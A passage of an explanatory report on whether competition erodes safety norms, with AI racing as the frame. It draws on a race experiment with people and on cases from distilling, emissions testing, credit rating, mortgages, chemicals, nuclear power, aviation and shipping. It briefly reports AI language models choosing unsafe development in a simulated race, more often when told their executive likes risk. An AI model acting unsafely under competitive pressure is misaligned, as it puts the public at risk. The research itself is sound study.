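The network may also not fit the companies that matter most. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all compete directly with one another, so they are equally connected, and their situation is closer to Han's original model. A network with hubs better describes the wider industry, in which thousands of smaller firms follow a few large ones. If a leading company drops a practice, many firms that never face the same competitive pressure may drop it too.

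### People in the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a version of the race online. Their main analysis covers 338 participants. Participants competed in pairs as companies developing a technology, and each chose safe or unsafe development in every round. The round payoffs were those of Han's model (1, 0.6, 2.4 and 2). A safe choice moved a player forward by one step and an unsafe choice by one and a half. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

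The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split them. The winner then faced a possible setback that would wipe out all their earnings. The loser faced no such risk. Each pair played with a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. If the maximum was 60 per cent and the winner had been unsafe in half the rounds, the chance of a setback was 30 per cent.

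Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data. They expected more safe choices at a 90 per cent risk than at 60 per cent, and expected people's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict their behavior in the race. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, players chose the unsafe option 56 per cent of the time at both levels of risk, and their choice of gamble did not predict their behavior in the race.

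The researchers added the 10 per cent version later, where the figure was 64 per cent. The difference from the other two versions was barely statistically significant, but the sessions were months apart and had different players. South Africans made up 69 per cent of players in the 10 per cent version and 23 per cent in the 60 per cent version. After adjusting for nationality, age, sex and choice of gamble, the researchers found no significant effect of the maximum risk on later choices.

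People may have taken so little notice of the 90 per cent maximum risk because a single unsafe choice carried much less risk and could be very profitable. If both players are unsafe throughout a nine-round race, each can expect about 7 units, compared with 59 if both are always safe. But a player who makes just one unsafe choice against a rival that is always safe gains a lead of half a step, which wins the whole prize, with only a 10 per cent risk of a setback over the nine rounds. That player can expect about 99 units.

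After finishing their planned tests, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices. The clearest was that players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so. The odds were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on which other factors the analysis included. A separate analysis that allowed for lasting differences between pairs gave a smaller estimate of about 1.3 times, which narrowly missed statistical significance, so part of the pattern may exist because some pairs were more reckless than others from the start.

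The evidence that falling behind makes players take more risks is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just made safe moves, those who were behind were more likely to make an unsafe move next, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048, where p is the probability of so large an effect arising by chance) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). After a player's own unsafe move, the estimated effect was reversed, with those who were ahead more likely to be unsafe again. A simpler analysis that ignored both players' previous moves also did not show that players who were behind took more risks.

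Searching data for patterns after the planned tests have failed makes a chance finding more likely, so both results need a new experiment to confirm them. The response to an opponent's move is the more believable result because it appeared in several versions of the analysis and because people also reciprocate in many other repeated games.

The experiment gives less support to the theory of selection. Fernández Domingos and Han built a model with four strategies, including one that begins unsafe and then copies its opponent. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model, at its main setting, predicted unsafe play 99 per cent of the time at the lowest maximum risk, 98 per cent at the middle one and 2 per cent at the highest. Unsafe play among the actual players did not collapse in this way. The researchers got a closer fit by assuming that success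 has very little influence on which strategies people copy and that people often change strategy at random. But a model with that much noise is little help in locating a real threshold.

### From two players to an industry

The experiment tested how people respond to a rival. It did not test selection, because no player went out of business and nobody could copy a winner from another pair, so it cannot show whether unsafe companies would grow at the expense of safe ones. It is relevant to what a company's managers might do when a competitor releases a model without the usual tests, since they may feel the same pull to respond in kind.

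Unlike managers, the players could not talk, sign an agreement or complain to a regulator, so they could answer an unsafe move only by making one. They also knew what their opponent had done in the previous round, whereas a company may learn of a rival's skipped test a year late or not at all, and may suspect a breach that never happened. An executive stands to gain or lose far more than £2, and usually has to persuade a board, a safety team and the company's lawyers before acting. It is hard to predict whether this would make companies more or less cautious than the players. The experiment also could not measure whether people would hold back for the public's sake, because nobody outside the race could be hurt.

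Players might also behave differently in groups of more than two, because an unsafe response to one rival would also hurt others who had stayed safe. Pham and colleagues had AI language models play the game in groups of three to five and found no consistent effect of adding competitors. GPT-5-nano acted unsafely 33 per cent of the time when it was last and 20 per cent when it was leading or tied for the lead. When the instructions described the company's executive as fond of risk, it acted unsafely 50 per cent of the time when last and 63 per cent when leading or tied. These results are a poor substitute for data on people. One small model that Pham and colleagues tested on the game recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out expected payoffs correctly only 17 per cent of the time.

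## Why have some industry norms collapsed under competition?

In the online race, a player could abandon safety only by making an unsafe move, which the opponent saw a round later. A company can also keep the test, the certificate or the membership while letting the practice behind it get worse.

Some industry norms collapsed through open defection, in which a company publicly stops following a norm, as American distillers did in 1996. Hollow compliance, in which companies keep a norm in name while doing less of what it requires, better describes what happened in emissions testing, credit rating, mortgage lending and the chemical industry. Rivals find out about an open defection at once and have to decide whether to punish it or copy it. They may not notice hollow compliance until customers drift away to more lenient companies, and the public may hear of it only after something has gone badly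 wrong.

### Whiskey on television

American distillers kept their advertisements off the radio from 1936 and off television from 1948. Their trade association, the Distilled Spirits Council, imposed the bans, as the Cato Institute's *Harmonizing Alcohol Ads* explains, and no law required them. In March 1996 one member, Seagram, showed a commercial for Crown Royal whiskey during an equestrian event on cable. By June the commercial was running on an NBC station in Corpus Christi, Texas. Seagram argued that the ban penalized distillers because beer and wine faced no restrictions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Other News* (1996).

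The White House asked distillers to uphold their ban on television ads. The Los Angeles Times' *Seagram Plans More TV Ads for Whiskey* reported that Seagram instead added commercials for Chivas Regal, which was losing sales. The Minnesota Daily's *Liquor industry ends era of responsible ads* recounts that the distillers' council dropped the ban for everyone on November 7. The ban had lasted 48 years and ended about eight months after the first breach.

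Seagram can't have taken many customers from other distillers in that time. Its commercials had run on little-watched stations in a handful of cities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *TV Regulators Are Focusing on Liquor Ads by Seagram*. More likely, the other distillers no longer wanted the ban either, and Seagram's move showed that nobody would defend it. In the Christian Science Monitor's *Furor Brewing Over Seagram Plan for More TV Liquor Ads*, the council's president said that television advertising was the industry's right. The council was the body best placed to punish Seagram, but it took Seagram's side. In the earlier example of five developers, a norm likewise fails once too few of them punish breaches.

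Outsiders had little power to punish Seagram. The chairman of the Federal Communications Commission called the company's commercials "a troubling new development", but the commission licenses broadcasters and does not regulate advertising, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Other News* of October 1996. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reported that Joe Kennedy, a congressman who had already introduced a bill to outlaw such commercials, asked the commission to investigate.

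The pressure on distillers seems to have come mainly from brewers. The Christian Science Monitor reported that sales of spirits had been falling for 15 years. Bourbon Plus' *Did You Know Liquor Ads Were Once Banned?* describes brewers using television to win market share from distillers between the 1970s and the 1990s. If that is right, competition between the two groups worked against restraint. Distillers all kept their ban on advertising, so none lost ground to another distiller, but as a group they lost ground to brewers, who had never adopted it.

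This evidence, from news reports and a trade press article, dates the events well but cannot show that the ban caused sales to fall, since drinkers' tastes may have changed anyway. Falling sales also don't explain why the ban lasted through most of the decline. Distillers may have feared that breaking it would bring a law against liquor advertising, and by 1996 they may have feared this less. In Britain, the distillers' self-imposed ban similarly ended as United Distillers prepared a television campaign for Bell's whisky, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

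The distillers' ban on television advertising was a norm of restraint, which companies keep by not doing something. A distiller either advertised or didn't, and anyone with a television could see a violation. Norms of technical safety, such as testing a product properly, instead require skilled work that a company can do well or badly. The closest equivalent to the ban for an AI developer would be a promise not to release a certain kind of model.

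The council's other rules on advertising outlived the ban. A review board hears complaints and urges companies to revise or withdraw offending advertisements. The Distilled Spirits Council's *Semi Annual Code Report July 2005 December 2005* states that members have always complied. This is the industry's own account, but the FTC (2003), the American consumer protection agency, found that the board reviewed complaints critically. These rules are less demanding than the ban was, because changing one advertisement is much cheaper for a distiller than giving up television advertising.

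### When the customer wants a lower standard

New York State requires emissions tests for cars and licenses private garages to carry them out. Because the state fixes the price, at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere, garages can attract customers by being lenient but not by charging less. Drivers want to pass, and a garage that fails them may lose their repair business, which can be worth far more than the test fee. Service and repairs for a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee came to more than $2,200 a year.

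*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010 and counted each garage's rivals within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks. Overall, 7 per cent of cars failed. Each additional rival raised a garage's pass rate by 0.07 percentage points, or 0.09 after adjusting for the area and the car's model, age and mileage. This means that each one turned roughly one failure in a hundred into a pass. The first rival had about three times the average effect.

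Bennett and colleagues also looked at 442 garages that tested only their own organization's vehicles, such as those of a city or an electric utility, and so had no customers to lose. These garages did not pass more cars when other garages were nearby. This makes it less likely that garages in crowded districts passed more cars because the cars there were better or because mechanics learned tricks from one another.

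The way the test works provides further evidence. A car's computer stores fault codes, which a mechanic can erase. Erasing them also resets several of the computer's self-checks, which then read "not ready" until someone has driven the car for a while. The test allowed two unready checks on cars from model years 1996 to 2000 but only one on newer cars, so it was easier to cheat with an older car. Each extra rival raised the pass rate by about 0.25 percentage points among the older cars but had practically no effect among the newer ones. It is hard to see how differences between neighborhoods, rather than cheating, could explain an effect limited to the older cars.

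In Bennett and colleagues' estimates, new garages responded more strongly to competition than established ones, but were more lenient only where they had about five or more rivals within two blocks. With no rivals nearby, their pass rate was 0.96 percentage points lower than that of established garages, and each rival narrowed this gap by 0.22 points. The average test took place at a garage with only 1.6 rivals, so the estimates support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that new garages led the race to the bottom. New garages did have good reason to worry about losing customers, since about three quarters of them stopped testing within two years.

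Much of the selection in favor of lenient garages came from customers. A driver whose car had failed its test was 11 per cent less likely to return to the same garage the following year, so strict garages would lose business to lenient ones even if no garage changed its policy. Legal penalties did little to offset this. In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 audits, revoked 66 licenses and suspended 109, penalizing fewer than 2 per cent of the garages in the study.

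Competition probably accounts for only part of the cheating. Earlier studies of California, Mexico and New York estimated that garages fraudulently passed between 20 and 50 per cent of the cars that should have failed. An extra rival changes the result for about 1 per cent. The full effect of competition must be larger, because garages further away compete too. But even a garage with no neighbors has a reason to please a driver who spends thousands of dollars on repairs. The state also helped to create the problem by letting garages that wanted a driver's business decide whether the car passed. Because prices were fixed, leniency was one of the few things a garage could offer.

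Credit rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, have a similar conflict of interest. The company that issues a bond usually pays for the rating, and a better rating lets it borrow more cheaply. The investors who rely on the rating read it for free. An agency's incentive to rate honestly is the value of being trusted in the future.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trusted rating agency expects future profits of 100. It can gain 15 now by inflating its ratings, with a 20 per cent chance that investors stop trusting it and the future profits disappear. The expected loss is 20, so the agency does better by rating honestly. If a new rival takes 40 per cent of those future profits, the expected loss falls to 12, and the agency now does better by inflating. This can happen even if the rival behaves well, because losing business to it makes the agency's good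 reputation worth less.

Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the business until a smaller agency, Fitch, expanded. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Because Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, could compare how the two older agencies behaved under more and less competition:

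- Their ratings rose. When Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher, about one company in five had a rating one step better. When the analysis followed the same companies over time, this fell to about one in nine and was only weakly significant.
- Their ratings told investors less. The link between a bond's rating and its yield was about a third weaker where Fitch's share was high than where it was low.
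- Standard & Poor's ratings predicted default less well. Where Fitch's share was low, companies with a speculative rating were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those with a safer, investment-grade rating. Where its share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

Borrowers shopping around for the most generous agency can't explain much here, because the two older agencies rated essentially all American corporate bonds whether or not the issuer paid. Becker and Milbourn also found no link between Fitch's share of an industry's ratings and that industry's profits or borrowing, which suggests that Fitch wasn't simply expanding in industries that were booming.

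Even so, the finding is disputed. In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) used the same measure of competition but adjusted for unobserved differences between industries, and found no relation between Fitch's share and ratings. This challenges the claim that ratings rose, and the results on yields and defaults may have the same flaw because they also depend on Fitch's share. A study of government debt from 2000 to 2016, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?*, found that the two older agencies' ratings were higher after Fitch gained share but lower after another agency, DBRS, did. None of this settles what happened to the mortgage-backed securities at the center of the 2008 crisis, which Becker and Milbourn left out.

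Competition can raise standards when the people who pay want accuracy and can soon tell whether they got it. Becker and Milbourn cite research in which competition improved stock analysts' forecasts. Investors pay for those forecasts indirectly and find out within months whether they were right, whereas a rated bond may take 20 years to mature. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023) summarizes a study in which companies under competitive pressure tended to spend more on safety and have fewer injuries. Companies that had engaged in misconduct later lost ground in their markets, but the effect was significant only where competition was strong. Thanassoulis (2022) shows in a theoretical model that small companies can resist misconduct even in a crowded market, for example if they respond to new entrants by specializing.

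These findings are compatible with the New York results if competition mainly strengthens whatever buyers reward. Drivers rewarded leniency, while investors who paid for forecasts rewarded accuracy.

### Lenders in a boom

Mortgage lending shows how a standard can slip without anyone breaking a rule. A lender can approve slightly weaker applicants each year and still review every application. American lending to subprime borrowers, whose credit histories made them risky, nearly tripled between 2000 and 2006 to $600 billion a year, rising from 9 to 20 per cent of all new mortgages.

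*Credit Booms and Lending Standards* (Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven, 2009) examined more than 50 million mortgage applications from those years in 387 metropolitan areas. It measured standards by the share of applications that lenders denied and by loan size relative to borrowers' income. Denial rates fell more where the number of applications grew faster, and those areas later had a sharper rise in late payments. Denial rates also fell more where more lenders competed, and established lenders turned down fewer applicants after new lenders entered their area. The new lenders often had access to cheaper funding. The paper concluded that competition had "forced" local lenders to lower their standards.

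The results fit theories in which lenders know different things about borrowers. When a stranger applies for a loan, the lender has to consider that a rival may already have checked and rejected that person. In a boom, many more of these applicants are new to the market, so lenders have less reason to be suspicious and are tempted to check less and lend before a rival does.

House prices were rising at the same time, which made it seem less risky to lend to someone who might not repay, because the lender could sell the house. Many lenders also passed on much of the risk by selling their loans to investors, a practice called securitization. Dell'Ariccia and colleagues found that both changes contributed to the fall in denial rates. The effects of credit growth and new lenders remained after they adjusted for these changes and for the kinds of people applying. But rising prices are difficult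 to separate from easy lending, since easy lending itself pushes up prices.

Comparing cities also can't show how much of the national decline in lending standards was due to competition. The study can explain why standards fell further in some cities than in others, but nationwide causes such as low interest rates affected every city at once and might have lowered standards everywhere even if no new lenders had entered.

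Later versions of the research put less emphasis on new lenders. The February 2008 draft by Dell'Ariccia and colleagues described the entry of new, large lenders as "triggering" the decline. By the 2009 version, entry "contributed" to it, and the abstract of the 2012 version in the *Journal of Money, Credit and Banking* puts growth in the demand for credit first. Competition from new lenders probably made an existing boom more dangerous, but it is a less convincing explanation for the boom itself.

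### A code without penalties

After a leak at a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, Americans lost confidence in the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990 the share who viewed it favorably fell from 30 to 14 per cent. Polls suggested that people who lived more than a few miles from a plant didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. In 1989 the industry's trade association created Responsible Care, a code that every member had to adopt.

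The code contained more than 100 management practices but set no pollution targets. Each company chose its own goals, assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. Laws against collusion limited how far the association could penalize its members. It could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but by the late 1990s it had never done so.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care code worked without sanctions. They used the toxic emissions that 3,606 plants reported to the government between 1987 and 1996, giving more weight to more poisonous chemicals. They compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for its size and line of business. Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members of the program. From 1990 on,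 members reduced their emissions more slowly than other companies, after adjusting for size and other differences.

This is weaker evidence against the code than it looks. When King and Lenox followed each company over time to control for lasting differences between companies, the gap between members and nonmembers was no longer statistically significant. Few companies joined or left in those years, so this test had little data on the effect of membership. But members did not appear to improve faster than nonmembers in any version of the analysis. The whole industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half, so an observer who looked only at members would have seen large reductions and might have credited the code.

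In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger criticized parts of that analysis and dealt more directly with who joined. Their method relies on companies joining as a whole. A company might join because regulators in New Jersey are pressuring its plant there, and its plant in Louisiana would then become a member too, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. Comparing plants like the one in Louisiana with similar plants owned by non-members gives a fairer estimate of the code's effect. The method fails if the company also sends cleaner technology from one plant to the other, although statistical checks for this are possible.

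The data covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. On average, Responsible Care did not reduce pollution for a plant of a given size. In some versions of the analysis, members' plants emitted 7 to 9 per cent more toxic air pollution than comparable plants, which would cancel about a year of the industry's usual progress.

King and Lenox suggest that membership in a safety program helped careless companies hide. Neighbors, regulators and campaigners had trouble telling careful members from careless ones, so a careless company could join, gain some protection from criticism and change little. In *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, Lenox (2004) distinguishes adverse selection, in which the companies with the most to hide have the most reason to join, from moral hazard, in which any company may take less care once membership shields it from scrutiny.

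Publicity could also address the problem the members shared. Pollution hurt chemical companies mainly by damaging the industry's reputation, which an association can defend without reducing pollution. By contrast, fishers who overfish a bay soon catch less, whatever the public thinks of them. Nash notes that trade associations have adopted environmental codes mostly in industries that citizens and governments distrust.

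The two studies are good evidence that a code without penalties may achieve nothing. But neither measured how much competition each company faced, so they don't show that competition made this code fail. Members may never have changed what they did, in which case the norm didn't collapse. In 2002 the program's managers replaced the old codes with a new management system and added mandatory security rules with outside verification, as the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported. King and Lenox contrast the original code with self-regulation in nuclear power, where a government regulator backed up the industry's own inspectors.

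### What the failed norms lacked

The five conditions proposed earlier fit these cases unevenly.

| Case | Lasting differences between groups | Gains for safer groups | Visible breaches | Cheap and effective punishment | No easy entry for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Liquor advertising** | Met, but they favored brewers, who had no ban | Not met. Distillers lost sales | Met | Not met | Not met. Brewers already advertised |
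| **Emissions tests** | Doubtful. Garages copied or matched lenient neighbors | Not met. Drivers preferred leniency | Mostly not met | Partly met. The state could revoke licenses but seldom did | Not met |
| **Credit ratings** | Doubtful. The older agencies seem to have moved together | Partly met, but less so as Fitch grew | Mostly not met. Errors took years to appear | Weak. Investors could stop trusting an agency | Partly met. Few agencies had official recognition |
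| **Mortgages** | Not met where local lenders followed newcomers | Not met during the boom | Partly met. Denial rates were public, but judging them was hard | Not met | Not met |
| **Responsible Care** | Met for membership, not for conduct | Mostly not met. The public judged the industry as a whole | Partly met. Emissions were public, but companies graded their own compliance | Not met | Not met. Non-members could sell chemicals |

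Careful companies did not reliably gain from their care in any of the five cases. Breaches were fully visible only in the advertising case, which was also the only one where companies broke the norm openly. Visibility may therefore affect how a norm fails more than whether it fails. A company that wants to stop complying has to say so and defend its decision when everyone can see the breach, as Seagram did, but when hardly anyone can see it, the company can quietly save the money and keep the reputation that comes with following the norm.

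The number of companies that have signed a code is poor evidence that the code is working. Every member of the chemical association had adopted Responsible Care, and every New York garage in the study was running the required test. Similarly, an AI developer could keep publishing its safety framework while cutting testing from six weeks to two, or while using tests that its newest model was sure to pass.

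The credit rating case counts somewhat against the idea that barriers to entry protect norms. American regulators recognized only ten agencies in 2008, and three of them had more than 90 per cent of the market. If Becker and Milbourn are right, this barrier did not protect the quality of ratings, because one serious new competitor was enough to lower it. Keeping reckless firms out of a market may still leave too much competition among the few firms already in it.

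These cases can't confirm the conditions, because all five norms failed, and norms that lasted may have lacked the same conditions. The order of events is a somewhat better test, but the results are mixed. New lenders arrived before established ones loosened their standards, as the conditions predict. Distillers had been losing sales for years before Seagram's first commercial, which also fits. But nothing in the reports suggests that breaches of the advertising ban had become harder to see or that penalties had weakened. Distillers had kept a costly promise for years with little apparent threat of punishment, until one of them tested whether the others still cared about it.

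## Why have other industry safety norms lasted?

The distillers' council sided with the member that broke its rule. The American nuclear industry's own inspectors instead criticized an electric utility whose reactor operators slept on duty, and their criticism helped force out its top executives in the late 1980s. Utilities had agreed to let engineers from other companies inspect and grade their plants, and they still do. Two other norms have lasted for decades: American airlines pool reports of their own mistakes, and European ports inspect foreign ships.

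### Nuclear power and shared fate

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission called for strict government standards, but it also told the industry to set and police its own standards. That December, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling later studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies and described how it worked in about 2010.

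INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years, with a team of about 20. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and a third were peers from other utilities who joined for that inspection only. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site and up to two more reviewing its findings. It examined the condition of the equipment and how people worked, and watched operators practise in a simulator.

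Only the utility's chief executive and the site's managers saw the results of an INPO evaluation. But once a year INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and told them every site's grade, from 1 (best) to 5. About 40 per cent of sites got a 1, and 10 to 15 per cent got a 3 or 4. A chief executive whose site got a 4 had to explain it to the others at the meeting. A 5 meant a shutdown, and no site had received a 5 since the late 1980s. At a larger dinner, the president congratulated only the plants with a 1.

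The grades also affected what a utility paid for insurance. Utilities insured their plants against damage through a mutual company, which could read the grades at INPO's office and charged the best sites less. No utility had ever left INPO, and one that did would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight, and would probably have risked losing its cover.

Utilities accepted all this because an accident at one plant harms the owners of every plant, a situation known as shared fate. The Three Mile Island accident stopped the American industry from expanding for about three decades. The Price-Anderson Act, which limits operators' liability, also ties them together by making them insure one another, as Devanney, a critic of the nuclear regulator, points out. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Rees's history of the industry's transformation, describes how utilities that had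 kept to themselves before the accident then united against the unsafe companies among them.

When an accident at one company would hurt the whole industry, companies have a reason to police one another, even if they have too little reason to be careful themselves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that skimping on training saves a utility 3 a year but adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of an accident that would cost each of the 26 utilities 100. The careless utility saves 3 and loses 1 on average, so it keeps skimping. The other 25 also lose 1 each on average, so together they would gain by paying up to 25 a year to stop it.

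Each utility would still prefer the others to pay for the policing, a problem called second-order free riding. INPO dealt with this by charging every member according to the number of reactors it owned. Its 2010 budget was $99 million, a little under $1 million for each of the country's 104 reactors.

INPO took years to gain real authority. Some members challenged it during its first five years, according to a presentation published by CSIS, a research institute in Washington, and senior executives responded by giving it more power. Its best-known test came at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by Philadelphia Electric. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems, including employees asleep on the job, and followed up with more inspections, meetings and letters. In June 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, proposed a $200,000 penalty for repeated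 operator errors, as the NRC later recounted. The plant's management still did not fix the problem.

The regulator shut Peach Bottom on March 31, 1987, after operators were repeatedly caught sleeping in the control room, the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987) reported. A panel convened by INPO condemned Philadelphia Electric's plan to reopen the plant. INPO called the plant "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", and the company's president resigned in February 1988, according to TMIA (2019), a campaign group.

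INPO thus pressed the company without success for more than two years while the plant was running, and succeeded only once the plant was closed and the company needed permission to reopen it. The Deepwater Horizon commission says that INPO's concerns prompted the shutdown order. If so, the two bodies relied on each other, because INPO knew about the problems and the regulator had the power to close the plant.

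The same commission reports that the industry cut its rate of collective radiation accidents to a sixth of its 1980s level and had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns. It cannot say how much of this was due to INPO, since new rules, better equipment and experience would also have helped. The commission may also be too generous to self-regulation, because it credits peer pressure with making Responsible Care a success, and the studies of chemical plants' emissions contradict that. The Union of Concerned Scientists has faulted INPO for inspecting some plants too leniently and has asked whether an industry-funded body can be impartial.

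A simpler explanation for why the norm lasted is that most utilities were local monopolies and could pass their costs on to customers, so a utility that spent more on safety did not lose business to a less careful one. This can be tested because, when some states later opened their electricity markets, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that had to compete on price. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) found that safety improved after the sales. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* corrected what it described as errors in such research and found much smaller effects on emergency shutdowns, which were not statistically significant when it excluded 2008 and 2009. Neither study found that competition had made the plants less safe.

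A reactor earns nothing while it is shut down, so an owner that sells power at market prices has good reason to prevent ordinary faults. That reason is weaker for a disaster too large for the owner to pay for. Hausman, writing for the LSE (2014), cautioned that nobody can directly measure the risk of a catastrophe and that nuclear plants still need strict regulation. The plant sales are therefore reassuring about everyday safety under competition, but they provide little evidence about the worst accidents.

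### How airlines learn from mistakes

Airlines can learn from many mistakes that hurt nobody. In the 1980s, large American airlines had about 3 accidents and 87 reported incidents per million departures, according to *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990). Incidents are dangerous events that do not cause serious injury or damage. Pilots will not volunteer such information if they could lose their jobs for it, so in the late 1990s the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began programs that let employees report honest mistakes without punishment.

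The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) gives the example of an airline crew that landed on a taxiway in 2017, at an airport without a control tower, and reported its own mistake. The pilots explained that they had seen only the taxiway lights, because a flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights. The airport could then fix the fault before another crew made the same mistake.

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which the FAA and the industry formed in 1997, uses such reports to design precautions that airlines adopt voluntarily. For example, reports showed that pilots were starting to ignore an alarm that warns of high ground, because it often sounded when there was no danger. The team worked out how to reduce the false alarms. By 2018 its members had adopted more than 100 precautions. *CAST Safety Enhancements* notes that the team has since become part of a broader U.S.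 Aviation Safety Team.

The fatality risk on American commercial flights fell by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008. The FAA gives the team part of the credit, along with new aircraft and regulations. But flying was becoming safer anyway. *Steady Improvement* (Werfelman, 2024) reports that a passenger's risk of death has roughly halved every ten years for five decades. By 2008, the American risk was only about a third of what that trend would predict, so the team may have made a large difference. However, fatal crashes are so rare that one bad year at the beginning or end of the decade could change the figure substantially.

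American airlines have competed much more on price since the government deregulated fares and routes in 1978. Rose studied 35 large airlines between 1957 and 1986 and found that accidents did not become more common after deregulation. This is evidence against the idea that price competition tends to destroy safety norms.

Money did matter, though. When an airline's operating margin (roughly, its profit before interest and taxes as a share of revenue) was 7.6 percentage points higher, its accident rate the next year was about 7 per cent lower, 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42. This estimate was only weakly significant, but it became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with its own record in other years. So the pattern can't be explained entirely by some airlines having managers who are better at both profit and safety. The link seemed strongest for smaller airlines,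 and Rose found no clear one for the largest.

A later study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 found a more complicated pattern. According to BYU's summary, airlines were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. A company may be most tempted to cut precautions when it has nearly reached a financial target. Commercial pressure seems to affect safety at some airlines even though a strict regulator oversees all of them.

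### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, software that Boeing had added to the plane kept pushing its nose down because one sensor gave a false reading. Boeing was competing with a new fuel-efficient Airbus model. It wanted to assure airlines that pilots who already flew the 737 would need little extra training, which gave it a reason to play down the new software. Boeing later admitted that two of its employees had deceived the FAA about the software.

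Confidential reporting was poorly suited to catching this problem before the first crash, because Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manuals, and pilots can't report a fault in a system they don't know exists. The FAA also relied on engineers employed by Boeing to approve parts of the company's designs. In 2011 the Deepwater Horizon commission had praised this arrangement as a good example of how industry and government could share experts. The FAA's *2026 AVS Workforce Plan* describes adding engineers to improve oversight of the companies to which the agency delegates such approvals.

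The crashes do not appear in the usual American safety figures. *Increase Aviation Safety* (2021) gives a rate of 0.65 deaths per 100 million people on board for the 2019 fiscal year, when both crashes happened, against a target of 5.9. That rate covers only American-owned carriers, and the two planes belonged to Indonesian and Ethiopian airlines. American airlines continued to cooperate successfully while one of their main suppliers was hiding a danger from them.

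### Ports that refuse unsafe ships

Every ship sails under a country's flag and has to follow that country's laws on safety, labor and pollution. Some countries sell their flag to owners anywhere and do little to check the ships. *Evading Corporate Responsibilities* (Vuillemey, 2020) found that these "flags of convenience" covered 19.6 per cent of container-ship tonnage in 1980 and 82.3 per cent in 2019. Owners were more likely to adopt one when freight rates were low, which suggests they did it to save money. Countries that enforced the rules lost ships to countries that didn't, much as strict garages in New York lost drivers.

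Public anger over a series of accidents led governments to look for a remedy that did not depend on the country where a ship was registered, as PortEconomics' *Port State Control inspections in the EU* recounts. Under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding of 1982, European countries agreed to inspect foreign ships in their ports and share the results, and Canada later joined. Inspectors can detain a dangerous ship, and the members can ban the worst ones from their ports. An owner can register a ship in Liberia without ever sending it there, but Dutch inspectors can still board it when it brings cargo to Rotterdam.

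In 2025 Paris MoU members carried out 16,474 inspections, detained 688 ships and banned 19, according to Human Rights at Sea's *Paris MoU report highlights Maritime Labour Convention non-compliance*. Detentions followed 4.18 per cent of inspections, up from 4.03 per cent in 2024 (Paris MoU, 2026). The increase does not necessarily mean that ships are getting worse, because inspectors choose many of the ships they board based on risk. Under a similar agreement in the Asia-Pacific region, inspections reached a record 35,546 in 2025 and the detention rate fell, according to the Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025*.

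The Paris MoU also places flags on a white, grey or black list according to how often inspectors have detained their ships over three years. Inspectors consider a ship's flag when deciding which ships to board. One badly kept ship can therefore bring more inspections on others with the same flag, which gives the register a reason to turn such ships away. Governments created this form of shared fate on purpose. DeSombre's *Flagging Standards* finds that pressure of this kind has led to a race to the middle, in which lax registers have raised their standards and traditional maritime countries have lowered theirs somewhat to keep their ships.

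Ship inspections seem to prevent losses. In *Estimated incident cost savings in shipping due to inspections*, Knapp, Bijwaard and Heij (2011) combined data on more than half a million ship arrivals with insurance values. They estimated that an inspection saves between $70,000 and $190,000 on average, depending on the type of ship. The median saving was between $20,000 and $45,000, so a minority of ships must account for much of the benefit.

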